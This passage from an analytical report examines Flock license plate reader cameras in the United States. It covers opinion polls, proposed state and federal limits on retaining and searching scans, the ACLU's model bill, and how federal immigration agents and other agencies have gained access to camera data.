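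Jeremy Thompson, the police chief of Elizabethtown, called the cameras the best advance in public safety in decades and said that "a few bad actors" shouldn't discredit them. Mitchell Davis III, police chief of Hazel Crest, Illinois, and president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, told Rankin (2026), in *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, that communities giving up plate readers were making "a huge mistake". He wants proper guidelines and accountability for misuse instead. His support shows that some Black police leaders don't see removal as the remedy, but it doesn't answer the ACLU's worry about false alerts in Black neighbourhoods.

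Local governments that already had the cameras were also satisfied, at least before the recent backlash. CLOSUP's *Assessment of investment in license plate readers*, from the University of Michigan, reports that in a 2024 survey in Michigan, 69% of them strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that plate readers "have been a worthwhile investment for your community". Many of these governments had presumably approved the purchase themselves, so the survey is weaker evidence of what residents think.

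### What the public wants

Opinion has moved against the cameras. A majority supported them in a 2025 survey, but opponents outnumbered supporters in a YouGov poll in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* and Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) found opponents further ahead in September. CivicScience, however, found more support than opposition in August.

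| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20,000 people | The cameras in respondents' own communities | 46% | 38% |
| CivicScience | US adults | Plate readers | 36% | 43% |
| National Policing Institute | 1,435 adults, opt-in online | Police use of plate readers in respondents' own communities | 54.4% | 34.6% |
| Navigator Research | 1,000 registered voters, plus extra interviews with minority groups | Police use of Flock cameras | About 53% | About 30% |

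The Navigator figures in the table are approximate, calculated from its reported 23-point gap and 17% unsure. Its question named Flock, which had just had weeks of bad press. Navigator also set a safety argument against the statement that fighting crime shouldn't require "putting everyone under constant surveillance", and 55% agreed with the statement. Few people like the sound of constant surveillance, so that result is weaker evidence of opinion on plate readers than the response to the simpler question.

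The National Policing Institute's poll is more informative because respondents chose what should happen to existing programmes. Police1's *Survey* reports that 44.8% would keep them with new restrictions, 15.6% would keep them as they are, and only a third would end them. So at least about a fifth of respondents opposed the cameras but did not choose to end existing programmes. Most respondents (88.3%) accepted using plate readers to find missing or abducted children, but only 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests.

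The ACLU's argument about chilling effects lacked direct evidence, and the same poll provides some. In it, 11.6% of respondents said that, during the previous 12 months, worry about the cameras had influenced their choice of route or their decision to make a trip at all. The sample was opt-in, and people may misremember or overstate what they did, but even half that share would be millions of adults.

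The answers about safeguards are somewhat encouraging for Flock and the police. The institute found that 57.5% said they would become more supportive if their police department adopted the safeguards they had picked, whereas one-sided messages moved people's policy preferences by less than five percentage points in either direction. Independent outside audits were the most popular safeguard.

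## The case for strict legal limits

The most popular option in the National Policing Institute's poll was to keep the cameras with new restrictions, and several groups have drafted laws to do that. Police would still get an alert when a stolen car passed a camera, and they could still search stored scans when investigating serious crimes. The laws would set an early deadline for deleting everyone else's scans and restrict who can look at them.

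Colorado's legislature considered strict limits in early 2026. Under Senate Bill 26-070, police would have needed a warrant to search scans more than 24 hours old, except in an emergency. CBS News reported that they would also have had to delete scans after four days unless they had a warrant or a supervisor's written justification, and that they would have needed a court order to share scans outside their jurisdiction.

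### Alerts without a history

The best argument for a law like this is that police can get alerts without storing scans. An alert concerns a plate that somebody already had a reason to list. Most of the ACLU's fears are about searches of stored scans, which can show where anyone has been. Langley estimates that a town that stored nothing would still get about half the system's value.

In *Letter in Support of Senate Bill 26-070*, Whitney (2026) made this case to Colorado's senators on behalf of the Institute for Justice. He stressed that hot lists would keep working and cited *Harvard Law Review* research showing that judges usually grant warrants quickly and on the first application. Justan Rice of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group that also supported the bill, told the senators that police can get a warrant by phone or online in minutes.

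The research eases the worry about delay, but it also suggests that judges won't reject many requests. A warrant rule would probably do more good by deterring improper requests before they reach a judge. An officer who wants to look up an ex-girlfriend can type "investigation" into a box, but may hesitate to swear to a false story in court.

Hawley draws a parallel with 1761, when the Boston lawyer James Otis challenged writs that let customs officers search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. Hawley writes that Otis accepted that officers had to make searches but objected to "open-ended authority without any limiting rules".

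Some proposals would also change who decides to put up the cameras. The Policing Project's *Comprehensive Legislation on Automatic License Plate Readers*, a model law from New York University, would require police to get express approval from elected legislators first. Police don't always get this approval now. According to Whitney, Denver's mayor approved a plate reader contract without going through the city council, and the city's auditor refused to sign it.

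### What deletion does

Warrants, stated reasons and audits all depend on somebody following the rules or noticing when an officer breaks them, but deletion works even if the person searching is dishonest. Once the police have deleted yesterday's scans, no jealous officer, immigration agent, hacker or future government official can use them to look up innocent journeys.

In the Norfolk case, the city's cameras photographed one plaintiff's car about 3.5 times a day. At that rate, police would hold about 105 records of the car at any moment with 30 days' retention, 74 with 21 days, 25 with seven days, and seven with 48 hours. Under New Hampshire's three-minute rule, they would usually hold none. From 48 hours of records, police could still learn that someone visited a clinic, but not that the person goes there every Tuesday.

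One weakness of deletion rules is that they can have exceptions. When Flock recommended seven-day retention in August, it also introduced an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular scans longer. The ACLU warned that a lot of data could be kept past seven days if searches themselves cause the system to preserve it, Stateline reported.

Deleting stored scans also doesn't prevent misuse of live alerts. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) describes a Florida deputy who put a young actress on a watch list in a rival company's system and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. He didn't need any stored scans. A law that allows watch lists therefore needs rules about who can add a plate and why.

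### The ACLU's model bill

The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill*, published in February 2026, is stricter than almost any law in force. It would ban all government use of plate readers, with listed exceptions. Police may compare scans with hot lists to find stolen cars, missing people, vehicles involved in felonies and vehicles registered to people with outstanding felony warrants. Agencies may also use the readers for tolls, parking and access to secured areas.

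The bill also lets police look for cars that are unregistered, uninsured or overdue for inspection. These are minor offences that poorer drivers are presumably more likely to commit. The bill forbids police from intentionally targeting this enforcement by race, ethnicity or income, but intent is hard to prove.

Police must delete scans after 48 hours unless they need them as evidence of one of the listed offences or a toll depends on them. An investigator who wants other scans for longer has to act fast:

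1. Before the 48 hours run out, the investigator sends the agency a sworn request that names the cameras or the plate, and the dates and times.
2. Within seven days, the investigator asks a court for an order, giving specific facts that show probable cause to believe the scans are relevant to a felony or missing person case.
3. If the investigator misses the deadline or the judge refuses, the agency destroys the scans immediately.

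This procedure might well have worked in the Brown University case. On the night of the shooting, police could have asked for every scan from the cameras around the campus. They didn't know about the grey Nissan yet, but the bill lets them name cameras instead of a plate, so they could already have had the images when the tip came in. The procedure is much less useful when nobody knows at first that a crime has happened, for example when a walker finds a body a week later.

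Short retention periods can also hurt innocent people. Chrisanna Elser, a Denver resident whom police wrongly accused of stealing a package, told Colorado's senators that a Flock camera had photographed her truck outside her tailor's shop at the time of the theft. The ACLU's bill gives criminal defendants the same right as investigators to have scans preserved, but its 48-hour limit will often pass before an innocent driver learns of the accusation. Elser still supported the Colorado bill, including its four-day limit.

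The model bill would keep any agency that followed it out of the national data-sharing pool. No outside body could have direct access to the agency's system, and an agency in another state would need a warrant or other court order for any scan. Police would also need a warrant to obtain scans from private cameras, so they couldn't get round the limits by buying data.

Under the bill, courts could not admit evidence that police obtained by breaking the rules, unless the evidence helped clear a defendant. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for actual damages or a flat $1,000, plus legal costs. The bill contains no criminal penalty and doesn't require audits, but it does require a yearly public report on how many matches each hot list produced and how many led to arrest and prosecution. Those figures would help both sides, since arguments about whether the cameras work tend to rely on anecdotes.

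The bill also has to address public records, where privacy can conflict with oversight. EFF objects that recent laws in several states block public access to plate reader data, and sometimes to information derived from it, even though reporters and campaigners have used such records to expose abuse. The ACLU's compromise keeps the scans secret and makes the search logs public with the plate numbers removed. Drivers could file a notarised request for records about their own car.

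But removing the plate numbers would stop drivers from looking themselves up in published logs, which is how some women in the Post's investigation learned that officers had been following them. Those women would have to ask the police instead, possibly the department that employs the man they suspect.

### Objections from police and from supporters of a ban

Police mostly object that they don't know which scans they will need until later. Eric Heil, the town manager of Avon, Colorado, wrote to the senators that his town sits on Interstate 70 and often has crime committed by people from outside the county. He wanted Avon's police to be able to keep scans for 30 days and search them without a warrant, and said the town knew of no misuse. CBS News also reported the objection that a four-day limit would destroy data that could help solve later crimes.

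Flock's own figures weaken the case for keeping scans for 30 days, because officers who search without a full plate mostly do so within a week, but the figures don't show that four days or 48 hours would be enough. Police departments could help settle this by publishing how old the useful scans were in the cases they solved.

Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises police agencies and technology vendors, told the Post that a warrant requirement could delay the response to an active threat. The exception for emergencies addresses most of that concern. Quinn worried more broadly that heavy restrictions could "chill the use of them altogether".

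HeraldNet reported that police in Lynnwood, Washington, thought an early draft of a state bill would stop them searching by anything except a plate number. Searching by model or colour had been a main selling point of Flock. Their objection is serious, because such a rule would have made the search in Providence impossible, even with a warrant and fresh scans.

Supporters of a ban think limits are too weak. Marlow welcomed the bills in Congress but said of keeping people safe from plate readers that "the only way to fully do that is with a ban" (Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*). A ban is easier to check, because residents can see whether a pole has a camera on it but not whether a company has deleted a file. If the cameras stay up, a later legislature can also lengthen the retention period without installing anything.

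Strict limits are also hard to pass. Colorado's sponsors dropped their bill for the year on 29 April (Institute for Justice, 2026). Legislators who won't accept a four-day limit are unlikely to accept a statewide ban, so the bill's failure gives campaigners a reason to go to city councils, which can cancel a contract without waiting for the state.

### How much law there is

The ACLU complains that the network has few regulations and little oversight, which is a fair criticism of Congress. The Congressional Research Service found no specific federal framework for police use of plate readers, only general laws on investigations and intelligence gathering. The country's roughly 18,000 police agencies therefore follow state law where it exists, and their own policies and contracts where it doesn't.

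The complaint is about half right at state level. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025) counted 23 states with a statute or rule on plate readers in September 2025. Rhode Island's covers only tolls, and Oklahoma's only a programme for catching uninsured drivers. Seventeen states limited how long agencies could keep scans, and the other 33 had no limit.

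Some of the limits are also very loose. Alabama allows five years, and Georgia allows 30 months. California is on the list because its Vehicle Code limits the state highway patrol to 60 days, but that rule doesn't apply to city police, so Los Angeles could agree to five years.

The table compares four states whose laws work in quite different ways.

| | New Hampshire | Virginia | California | Illinois |
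|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 3 minutes, unless the scan matches a hot list | 21 days | 60 days, highway patrol only | No limit |
| Permitted uses | Checking plates against hot lists | Criminal investigations, missing or endangered people, hot-list alerts | Each agency sets its own in a published policy | No general list |
| Sharing outside the state | Almost nothing to share | Barred | Barred | Allowed, but not to investigate immigration offences, abortion or gender-affirming care |
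| Audits | Not required, but agencies must file reports | Required, by the agency itself | Not on LAPPA's list, but agencies must keep access logs | Not on LAPPA's list |
| Penalties | An agency can lose the use of its readers, and the attorney general can confiscate them | Misuse is a crime, and the state can't use the evidence in court | Civil damages | None on LAPPA's list |

New Hampshire's law needs the least enforcement because it leaves so little data to misuse. Virginia allows a searchable history but regulates its use. Illinois has mainly restricted the purposes for which outsiders can search, and its rule has been the easiest to break because an officer in another state can simply give a different reason. A presentation on the New Mexico Legislature's website said the Illinois law "needs enforcement" and called for meaningful penalties.

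According to Policing Project counts cited by the Post, 13 states require police to audit officers' use of plate readers, and at least eight have made misuse a crime of its own. The second count is fairly well supported, since LAPPA listed eight states with criminal penalties in 2025 and Kentucky has since created a misdemeanour. But Idaho, one of the eight on LAPPA's list, is doubtful. The state's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, told the Post that misuse there isn't a "standalone crime" and that he was working with legislators to fix the gap.

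The count of 13 states requiring audits seems high. LAPPA found only seven: Alabama, Idaho, Maryland, Minnesota, Montana, North Carolina and Virginia. Newer laws may explain some of the difference, as may how "audit" is defined. Adding the states where agencies must file statistical reports brings LAPPA's total to 13, though that could be a coincidence. New Mexico's "yearly audit", for example, includes the number of cameras, the purposes of searches and a list of unauthorised uses. An agency could produce most of that without anyone checking whether a particular officer's stated reason was true. Outside audits were the most popular safeguard in the National Policing Institute's poll, but only Alabama and Minnesota required them.

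Legislatures are paying much more attention to license plate readers. In 2025, lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted any, and California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one, according to Stateline's *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws*. In 2026, lawmakers in 35 states proposed nearly 100 bills, according to the Statehouse Reporting Project's *State lawmakers propose guardrails*.

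Washington's new law, Senate Bill 6002, lets police use plate-reading cameras only to investigate felonies and gross misdemeanours, and to find stolen vehicles, people with arrest warrants and people who are missing or in danger. Police must delete scans after 21 days, except those they flag as evidence. Critics thought 21 days was too long and the list of uses too broad, according to Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers* described a stricter early version of the bill, which banned cameras outside hospitals, schools, food banks and churches, and let only academic researchers request the data as public records.

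Kentucky's House Bill 58 is looser. It lets agencies keep scans for 90 days and makes misuse a misdemeanour. The permitted purposes include "promoting public safety" and "deterring crime", according to a summary by the tracking service BillTrack50. Almost any police search seems to fit under one of them. Within months, members of both parties were talking about going further. Daniel Elliott, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, said he could probably support a warrant requirement with an exception for emergencies, WVXU reported.

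The Connecticut General Assembly's judiciary committee introduced *An Act Concerning Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026), which defines plate reader data broadly. EFF opposed the state's legislation while it was pending because it would have blocked public oversight.

Washington's 21-day limit and Kentucky's 90-day limit are both longer than the seven days Flock now recommends. The statutes are still useful because they bind every agency in the state, while Flock's existing customers can ignore its recommendation. But a 90-day limit doesn't restrain a department that already deletes its data after 30 days.

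### Congress investigates

Sen. Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation on 26 August with a letter to Langley, which Hawley's office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026). "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built," he wrote, and he gave Flock until 8 September to produce documents. He also said he wanted police to have tools to catch offenders. On 3 September he sent similar letters to Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026).

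Hawley then invited the four chief executives to a hearing of his subcommittee on 23 September. All four declined, including Langley. A Verkada spokesperson told Roll Call that the company's chief executive couldn't attend, that it was providing information, and that it has no national network.

The senators heard instead from critics and from Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver whom police had wrongly arrested. Durbin, the senior Democrat, said there was a balance between privacy and security and that "Congress needs to lead the way". Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer, asked for independent security testing of the companies' systems, which most of the debate about police searches overlooks. Hawley criticised the manufacturers for relying on their customers to police themselves, as Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*.

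### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed limits ranging from a warrant rule to a near-ban, but most of their bills do not cover the ordinary case, in which a city pays for its own cameras and lets its own officers search them.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main terms | Effect on cameras a city pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8470 | Warrant for police searches of certain data held by third parties, with no exception for plate reader data | Some searches may need a warrant |
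| Perry–García highway amendment (May) | No plate readers, except for tolls, for recipients of federal highway money | Bans most uses if the city takes the money |
| H.R. 9716, the PRIVACY Act (July) | Warrant for federal access to state and local camera data, and limits on how long federal agencies keep it | Restricts federal searches only |
| H.R. 9800, the Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act (July) | No federal purchase, use or access, and no federal money for state and local systems | Ends federal access only |
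| Krishnamoorthi's bill | Some transport money only for states that ban plate readers, except for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people | Bans most uses in states that comply |
| H.R. 10221, the Flock-Off Act (September) | No federal money for the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security | None |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (September) | Ten-day retention, written approval for searches, supervisor audits, no facial recognition | Applies in full |
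| Ban Flock Act (October) | No federal use, access or funding, and a right to sue the federal government | Ends federal access only |

H.R. 9800, from Tennessee Republican Tim Burchett, would also require federal agencies to delete, within 30 days, any data they had gathered unlawfully and to keep it out of court. H.R. 9716 would generally set a 30-day limit on how long federal agencies can keep data they obtain with a warrant, but The Washington Times (2026) notes that it sets no limit for the state or local database the data came from. The Attorney General would also have to keep a list of the surveillance devices that state and local police use.

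Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act on 2 October. Cox (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*, says the bill would stop federal agencies from using plate readers, and Scripps News' *New bill would bar federal government use of Flock cameras* (2026) adds that it would cut off their access to the data. A city could still lease Flock cameras with local money. Police1 points out that the Flock-Off Act, from the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie, has the same gap.

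That gap matters because the cameras are cheap. The Post reports a price of around $3,000 per camera a year, so a town with ten cameras pays about $30,000 a year, which many towns could afford without federal help. The bills would have more effect on federal agencies. EPIC and its allies warned in May that the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on a nationwide plate reader system. Both the Ban Flock Act and H.R. 9800 would stop that purchase.

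Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act comes closest to setting strict national limits. It would also apply to Flock's competitors and would stop companies and local governments from selling or sharing the data with anyone outside government. It is milder than the Colorado bill because it requires only written approval for searches and lets police keep scans for ten days instead of four. But it would restrict police in most states far more than current rules do, and it would require police in Washington and Virginia to delete scans sooner than their state laws do.

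Krishnamoorthi's bill would attach conditions to federal money, because Congress generally can't order states to pass laws. Whitney suggested the same method to the senators, proposing that police funding go to states and cities that adopt limits like those in the Institute for Justice's model law.

Bills that restrict funding can also affect cameras their sponsors may not have meant to restrict. King (2026), in *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement*, reports that one such bill would withhold federal money from municipalities that spend it on speed or red-light cameras. These cameras raise a different privacy question because they don't record everyone.

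The Perry–García amendment seems to have failed, since the Congressional Research Service wrote in September that it "would have prohibited" plate readers for recipients of highway money. The other proposals had not become law by 10 November, when Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) counted at least nine pending or expected. Smalley reported that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for votes after the elections. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

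## Who can search the cameras

Most of the bills in Congress would cut off federal agencies' access to the cameras. Flock responds that no outside agency can search a city's cameras unless the city agrees. In a letter his office published, Sen. Josh Hawley described "a national database that customers can search", while Flock describes thousands of separately owned collections of scans. Hawley's description is more accurate when an officer has a complete plate number, because one search can then cover tens of thousands of cameras. An officer who has just a description of the car can search another agency's cameras only if that agency has opened them to the officer's department or state.

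### Access in return for access

Wyden (2025) noted in an October letter to Langley that, by default, only the customer that pays for a camera can search it, but most police customers change that setting. Flock told the senator's office in August 2025 that 75% of those customers had joined national lookup. The company had little reason to exaggerate to a senator who was investigating it.

Wyden thinks so many agencies joined partly because they can search the national pool only if they add their own cameras. A town that shares ten cameras can search some 80,000. This helps the town's officers, who can now look for a stolen car three states away, but it also lets officers three states away look up local drivers. Few police chiefs would turn down that access, and a chief who later wants to leave has to give it up, while losing ten cameras barely affects the other agencies.

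The 75% therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of towns wanted a national network, and some may not have known they were in one. ASIS International, a trade body for security professionals, quotes a warning that "consent on paper is not the same as a decision in fact", and mentions a police chief who hadn't known his department had opted into nationwide lookup.

An agency that joins the pool also shares with agencies that join later, so a council that agreed in 2023 to share with "participating agencies" couldn't have known which agencies those would be in 2025.

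Agencies that stay out of the national pool can still share data widely through one-to-one arrangements. *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes an example from Gig Harbor, Washington. A council member there had heard that neighbouring Puyallup belonged to 593 networks, and asked the police chief what would stop Puyallup from spreading Gig Harbor's data across all of them. As Flock describes its settings, Puyallup could not pass on its access. But a Puyallup officer could run a search on behalf of someone in any of the 593 networks and share the result, and Gig Harbor would see only Puyallup's name in its log.

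In May 2025, Flock's sharing settings let a Texas sheriff's office search about 83,000 cameras at once. Flock reported about 120,000 active cameras more than a year later, so the search covered at least two-thirds of the network, unless the network shrank in between. 404 Media reported that Flock has since closed cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia to outside agencies because state laws restrict sharing.

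### Federal agents with their own accounts

Flock Safety states in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) that ICE "does not have direct access to Flock cameras, systems, or data". Federal agents have used several methods to get the data, and how reassuring Flock's statement is depends on those methods.

In 2025 some federal agencies had their own Flock accounts through pilot projects, which Flock first denied and Langley then acknowledged that August. Flock told Wyden's office that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had run about 200 searches and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) about 175. The Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service also had access. Langley wrote that the CBP and HSI pilots were meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution.

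CBP's pilot ran from 9 May to 24 August, according to a Flock blog post quoted by the critics' site Have I Been Flocked. That makes 200 searches only about two a day, but each could cover many cameras. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to report that the agency regularly searched cameras on that scale. One of the departments told 404 Media it hadn't known it was sharing with CBP.

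The department was unaware because Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users, as Langley conceded. An administrator had no simple way to give other police forces access without also giving it to the Border Patrol. Flock then gave federal agencies their own category and said it would no longer add them to statewide or national lookup.

HSI, a branch of ICE, had direct access for part of 2025, so Flock's statement, first published in January 2026, can be true only of the present. In January Flock said it did not work with ICE "or any other sub-agency of the Department of Homeland Security", but by October the opening answer covered only ICE. A city that relied on the broader promise should ask whether Flock has taken on another Homeland Security customer, though the change in wording doesn't prove that it has.

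### Federal agencies that a city lets in

A city can also give a specific federal agency access to its cameras. Police in Richmond, Virginia, did this for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which investigates gun crime. Stanley reports that in June 2025 the police learned the ATF had been making immigration-related searches without telling the city, and they ended the arrangement.

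Flock's statement about ICE is accurate in this case because the ATF isn't ICE, but it wouldn't reassure an immigrant in Richmond. One-to-one sharing lets a city choose which agency gets access, but in Richmond it gave the police no control over what the agency searched for. The same risk applies wherever a community agrees to share with Flock's current federal customers, such as national parks and military bases.

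### Searches that local officers run for ICE

Local officers ran most of the immigration searches that have come to light. 404 Media published the first count in May 2025, in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Anonymous researchers had asked the police in Danville, Illinois, for their network audit, a log of every search, by any agency, that included Danville's cameras. The reporters read the reasons officers had typed, such as "ICE WARRANT" and "illegal immigration", and asked police departments about them. They found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had also mentioned ICE under President Biden, but every search with "immigration" as the stated reason came after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

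According to Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025), the Danville logs contain more than 4 million searches, so the 4,000 are about one in a thousand. The real share could be higher or lower.

Some of the 4,000 searches may have been about serious crimes by immigrants, as The Independent pointed out, and one investigation can produce several searches. But the count would miss any search for which the officer typed a vague reason. Wyden cites a separate set of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, obtained by EFF. In more than 14% of them, or about 1.6 million, the reason given was just the word "investigation" with no case number. If one in a hundred of those concerned immigration, there would be another 16,000 immigration searches. The Barbed Wire (2025) adds that the Danville log leaves out any search that didn't cover Danville's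 cameras.

Denver has since counted more than 1,400 immigration-related searches, and Dayton more than 7,000. Adding these to Danville's 4,000 could count the same search three times, because a national search appears in the log of every agency whose cameras it covers. The effect is clearest in Syracuse, New York, where police around the country searched the city's data 4.4 million times, according to Stanley. Most were presumably looking for cars that had never been near Syracuse.

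Wyden says that in several cases local police also gave federal agents their Flock log-ins, which the agents used to run immigration searches. Those searches appear in the log as the local officer's. When Flock paused the pilots in August 2025, Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice (2025), said the change would do "very little", because federal agents could still ask local police for a search or a password.

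Flock's statement is true, but it doesn't address searches run at ICE's request. In their July 2026 article, Marlow and Stanley argued that the dispute had always been about whether ICE could get the data by any means. Responding to critical reports, Flock Safety said that working with federal agencies is "wholly up to" its local customers. But in national lookup, the agency that decides to help ICE usually doesn't own the cameras being searched.

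The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, whose officers police hunting and fishing, gave reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." for some of its Flock searches. 404 Media found in an audit log running into January 2026 that each of these searches covered more than 5,000 networks. Stanley told the reporters he doubted that many cities had considered Florida's wildlife officers when they debated the cameras.

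Officers ran these searches after Flock had introduced new safeguards, and they didn't hide their purpose. The reasons in the log look like choices from a menu, which software could easily have blocked. Thousands of agencies were either content to help with civil immigration enforcement or had never changed their settings. The log doesn't show how many were in each group, though I expect inertia explains a good deal of it in cities whose councils oppose ICE.

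Filters work only when officers are honest about their reasons for searching. By October 2025, the filter Flock had introduced for Illinois also covered cameras in California, Colorado, Washington and Oregon. Wyden first welcomed the filter for Oregon but later decided it was close to useless, because an officer can type "investigation" as the reason. A department can make its own officers pick a reason from a menu, but when Wyden wrote, it couldn't make officers elsewhere do so. Until 18 August 2025, an agency could also set its system to ask for a case number and no reason. Flock removed that option shortly after Wyden's office asked about it.

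### The abortion search in Johnson County

The Texas search of 83,000 cameras took place on 9 May 2025. Two Democratic members of Congress, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), wrote in a letter to Langley that an officer at the Johnson County Sheriff's Office had used national lookup to look for a woman and entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal.

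Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his deputies were trying to get her to a hospital. Flock backed this account, saying deputies had been looking for a missing person, and called the press coverage misleading.

EFF later obtained records of the case, including a sworn affidavit in which the lead detective described a death investigation. Deputies had opened it after the woman's partner reported an abortion, and they collected evidence of the abortion from him. They also consulted prosecutors about charging her, but the prosecutors said Texas law didn't allow it.

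King's account of the family's fears may be true, since deputies can worry about a woman's health and investigate her at the same time. But the affidavit makes it much harder to believe his denial that the search had anything to do with enforcing abortion law. Flock had also vouched for its customer's explanation without being able to check it.

The case came to light only because the officer typed the word "abortion" in the reason for the search. If the officer had typed "death investigation", the detective's own term for the case, the reason would have been accurate and a filter for abortion searches would probably not have caught it.

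### When the settings failed

In all these cases, someone local had at least agreed to share. In other cases, agencies gained access to cameras whose owners had not agreed, which is more damaging to Flock's argument about local control.

Federal agencies searched a camera at one intersection in Mountain View, California, between August and November 2024. The city hadn't consented, and someone had switched on national lookup without telling city officials, according to *Documented Misuse*, a page on the anonymous campaign site Fuck Flock. Flock says it "never enrolls agencies in automatic data sharing", which was untrue in Mountain View if the site's account is right.

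In Pflugerville, Texas, more than 400 agencies had access to the city's cameras, though the city had authorised only 83. Eight agencies in Arizona searched the system without contracts. Free trial accounts, which still let officers look up real drivers, might explain the Arizona searches, since Flock has described its federal pilots as a way for prospective customers to test the product.

City of Berkeley (2026) lists more examples in recommendations from its police accountability board. In Eugene, Oregon, the police ordered a camera shut down, but Flock switched it back on, and the department learned of this from a resident. In Illinois, the Secretary of State's audit found in August 2025 that Flock had broken state law by letting CBP access the state's license plate data through national lookup.

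The board's list also includes El Cajon, California. The state's attorney general sued the city in October 2025, alleging that it had shared data with federal agencies in violation of state law. That allegation supports a different argument, that the problem is too much local control.

A few failures among thousands of customers don't establish a failure rate, and most administrators' settings may well work as intended. Still, these mistakes are hard for a city to discover. Mountain View's camera was open for about three months, and an administrator who checks the sharing page once a year could easily miss a lapse of that length. Comparing the agencies in the search log with those the city has approved would be a better check.

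### Cameras in car parks

Police can also search cameras that private organizations share with them. 404 Media reported in 2025 that Home Depot and Lowe's had shared hundreds of Flock cameras with police. Homeowners' associations can also share theirs.

Langley's argument about elected councils doesn't apply to these cameras. A homeowners' association at least has an elected board, though the delivery driver who passes its gate has no vote. At a hardware shop, a company decides whether police can search the scans of everyone who parks there. Customers can shop elsewhere if they notice the camera and know what it does, but most probably don't.

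Private cameras also make it hard to tell how large the network is in any one place. News From The States cites a crowdsourced map with about 636 Flock cameras in West Virginia, including three in the car parks of a South Charleston shopping centre. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, testified to the state's Joint Committee on Government Organization on 9 November 2026. When Delegate Kayla Young asked him how many customers Flock had in the state, he said it was a small number, then that he didn't know it, and finally that he believed it was "around 10, possibly now 11" (McElhinny, 2026, *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again*).

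If both figures were right, each customer would have about 60 cameras, which is a lot for towns in West Virginia. Perhaps Haley was counting only police and local governments, or leaving out chains headquartered elsewhere. The map may also be wrong. Haley couldn't tell Young how many cameras there were either, but he promised to find out.

The committee had been asking about access for months. Members sent Flock written questions after its August testimony, and in October four of them threatened a subpoena because it still hadn't answered them fully. The Intelligencer's *W.Va. Lawmakers, Flock Safety Representatives Spar Over Information Requests* (2026) reports that they also refused to meet the company privately until it replied in writing. Much of the 90-minute discussion in November was about where the images go and who can see them. Haley told the lawmakers he was "puzzled" by their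 tone.

### What it means to sell data

Flock says that it doesn't sell data and that police departments own the data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into ‘unprecedented’ scale of Flock surveillance*. Marlow replied with the comparison to Ford and its steering wheels. Flock and Marlow are using the word "sell" differently.

Flock denies selling copies of the scans, as a data broker would. It also states in its standard terms that the customer owns its data and that Flock will not sell it. Neither Marlow nor Hawley has produced an example of such a sale, and Hawley's letter asked the company to explain how it stores or sells driver data.

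Marlow means that customers pay Flock and get to search data they didn't collect. This is plainly true, because access to other customers' cameras is a large part of what a police department gets for its lease payments. California's consumer privacy law defines a sale to include making personal information available to a third party for money or something else of value. Flock's arrangement looks a lot like a sale under that definition, whether or not the law covers police contracts. It makes little difference to a driver whether a distant police force bought a copy of the scan or a subscription that lets it view the scan.

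Owning the data also gives a city less control than it might expect. At an August briefing, Flock's Kevin Kane told West Virginia lawmakers that customers own all of the data, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Interim Report* (2026). Douglas and Schulz's *Lawmakers Appear Skeptical In Surveillance Camera Discussion* reports that a delegate at the same meeting worried that vague terms could let Flock share the data with federal agencies.

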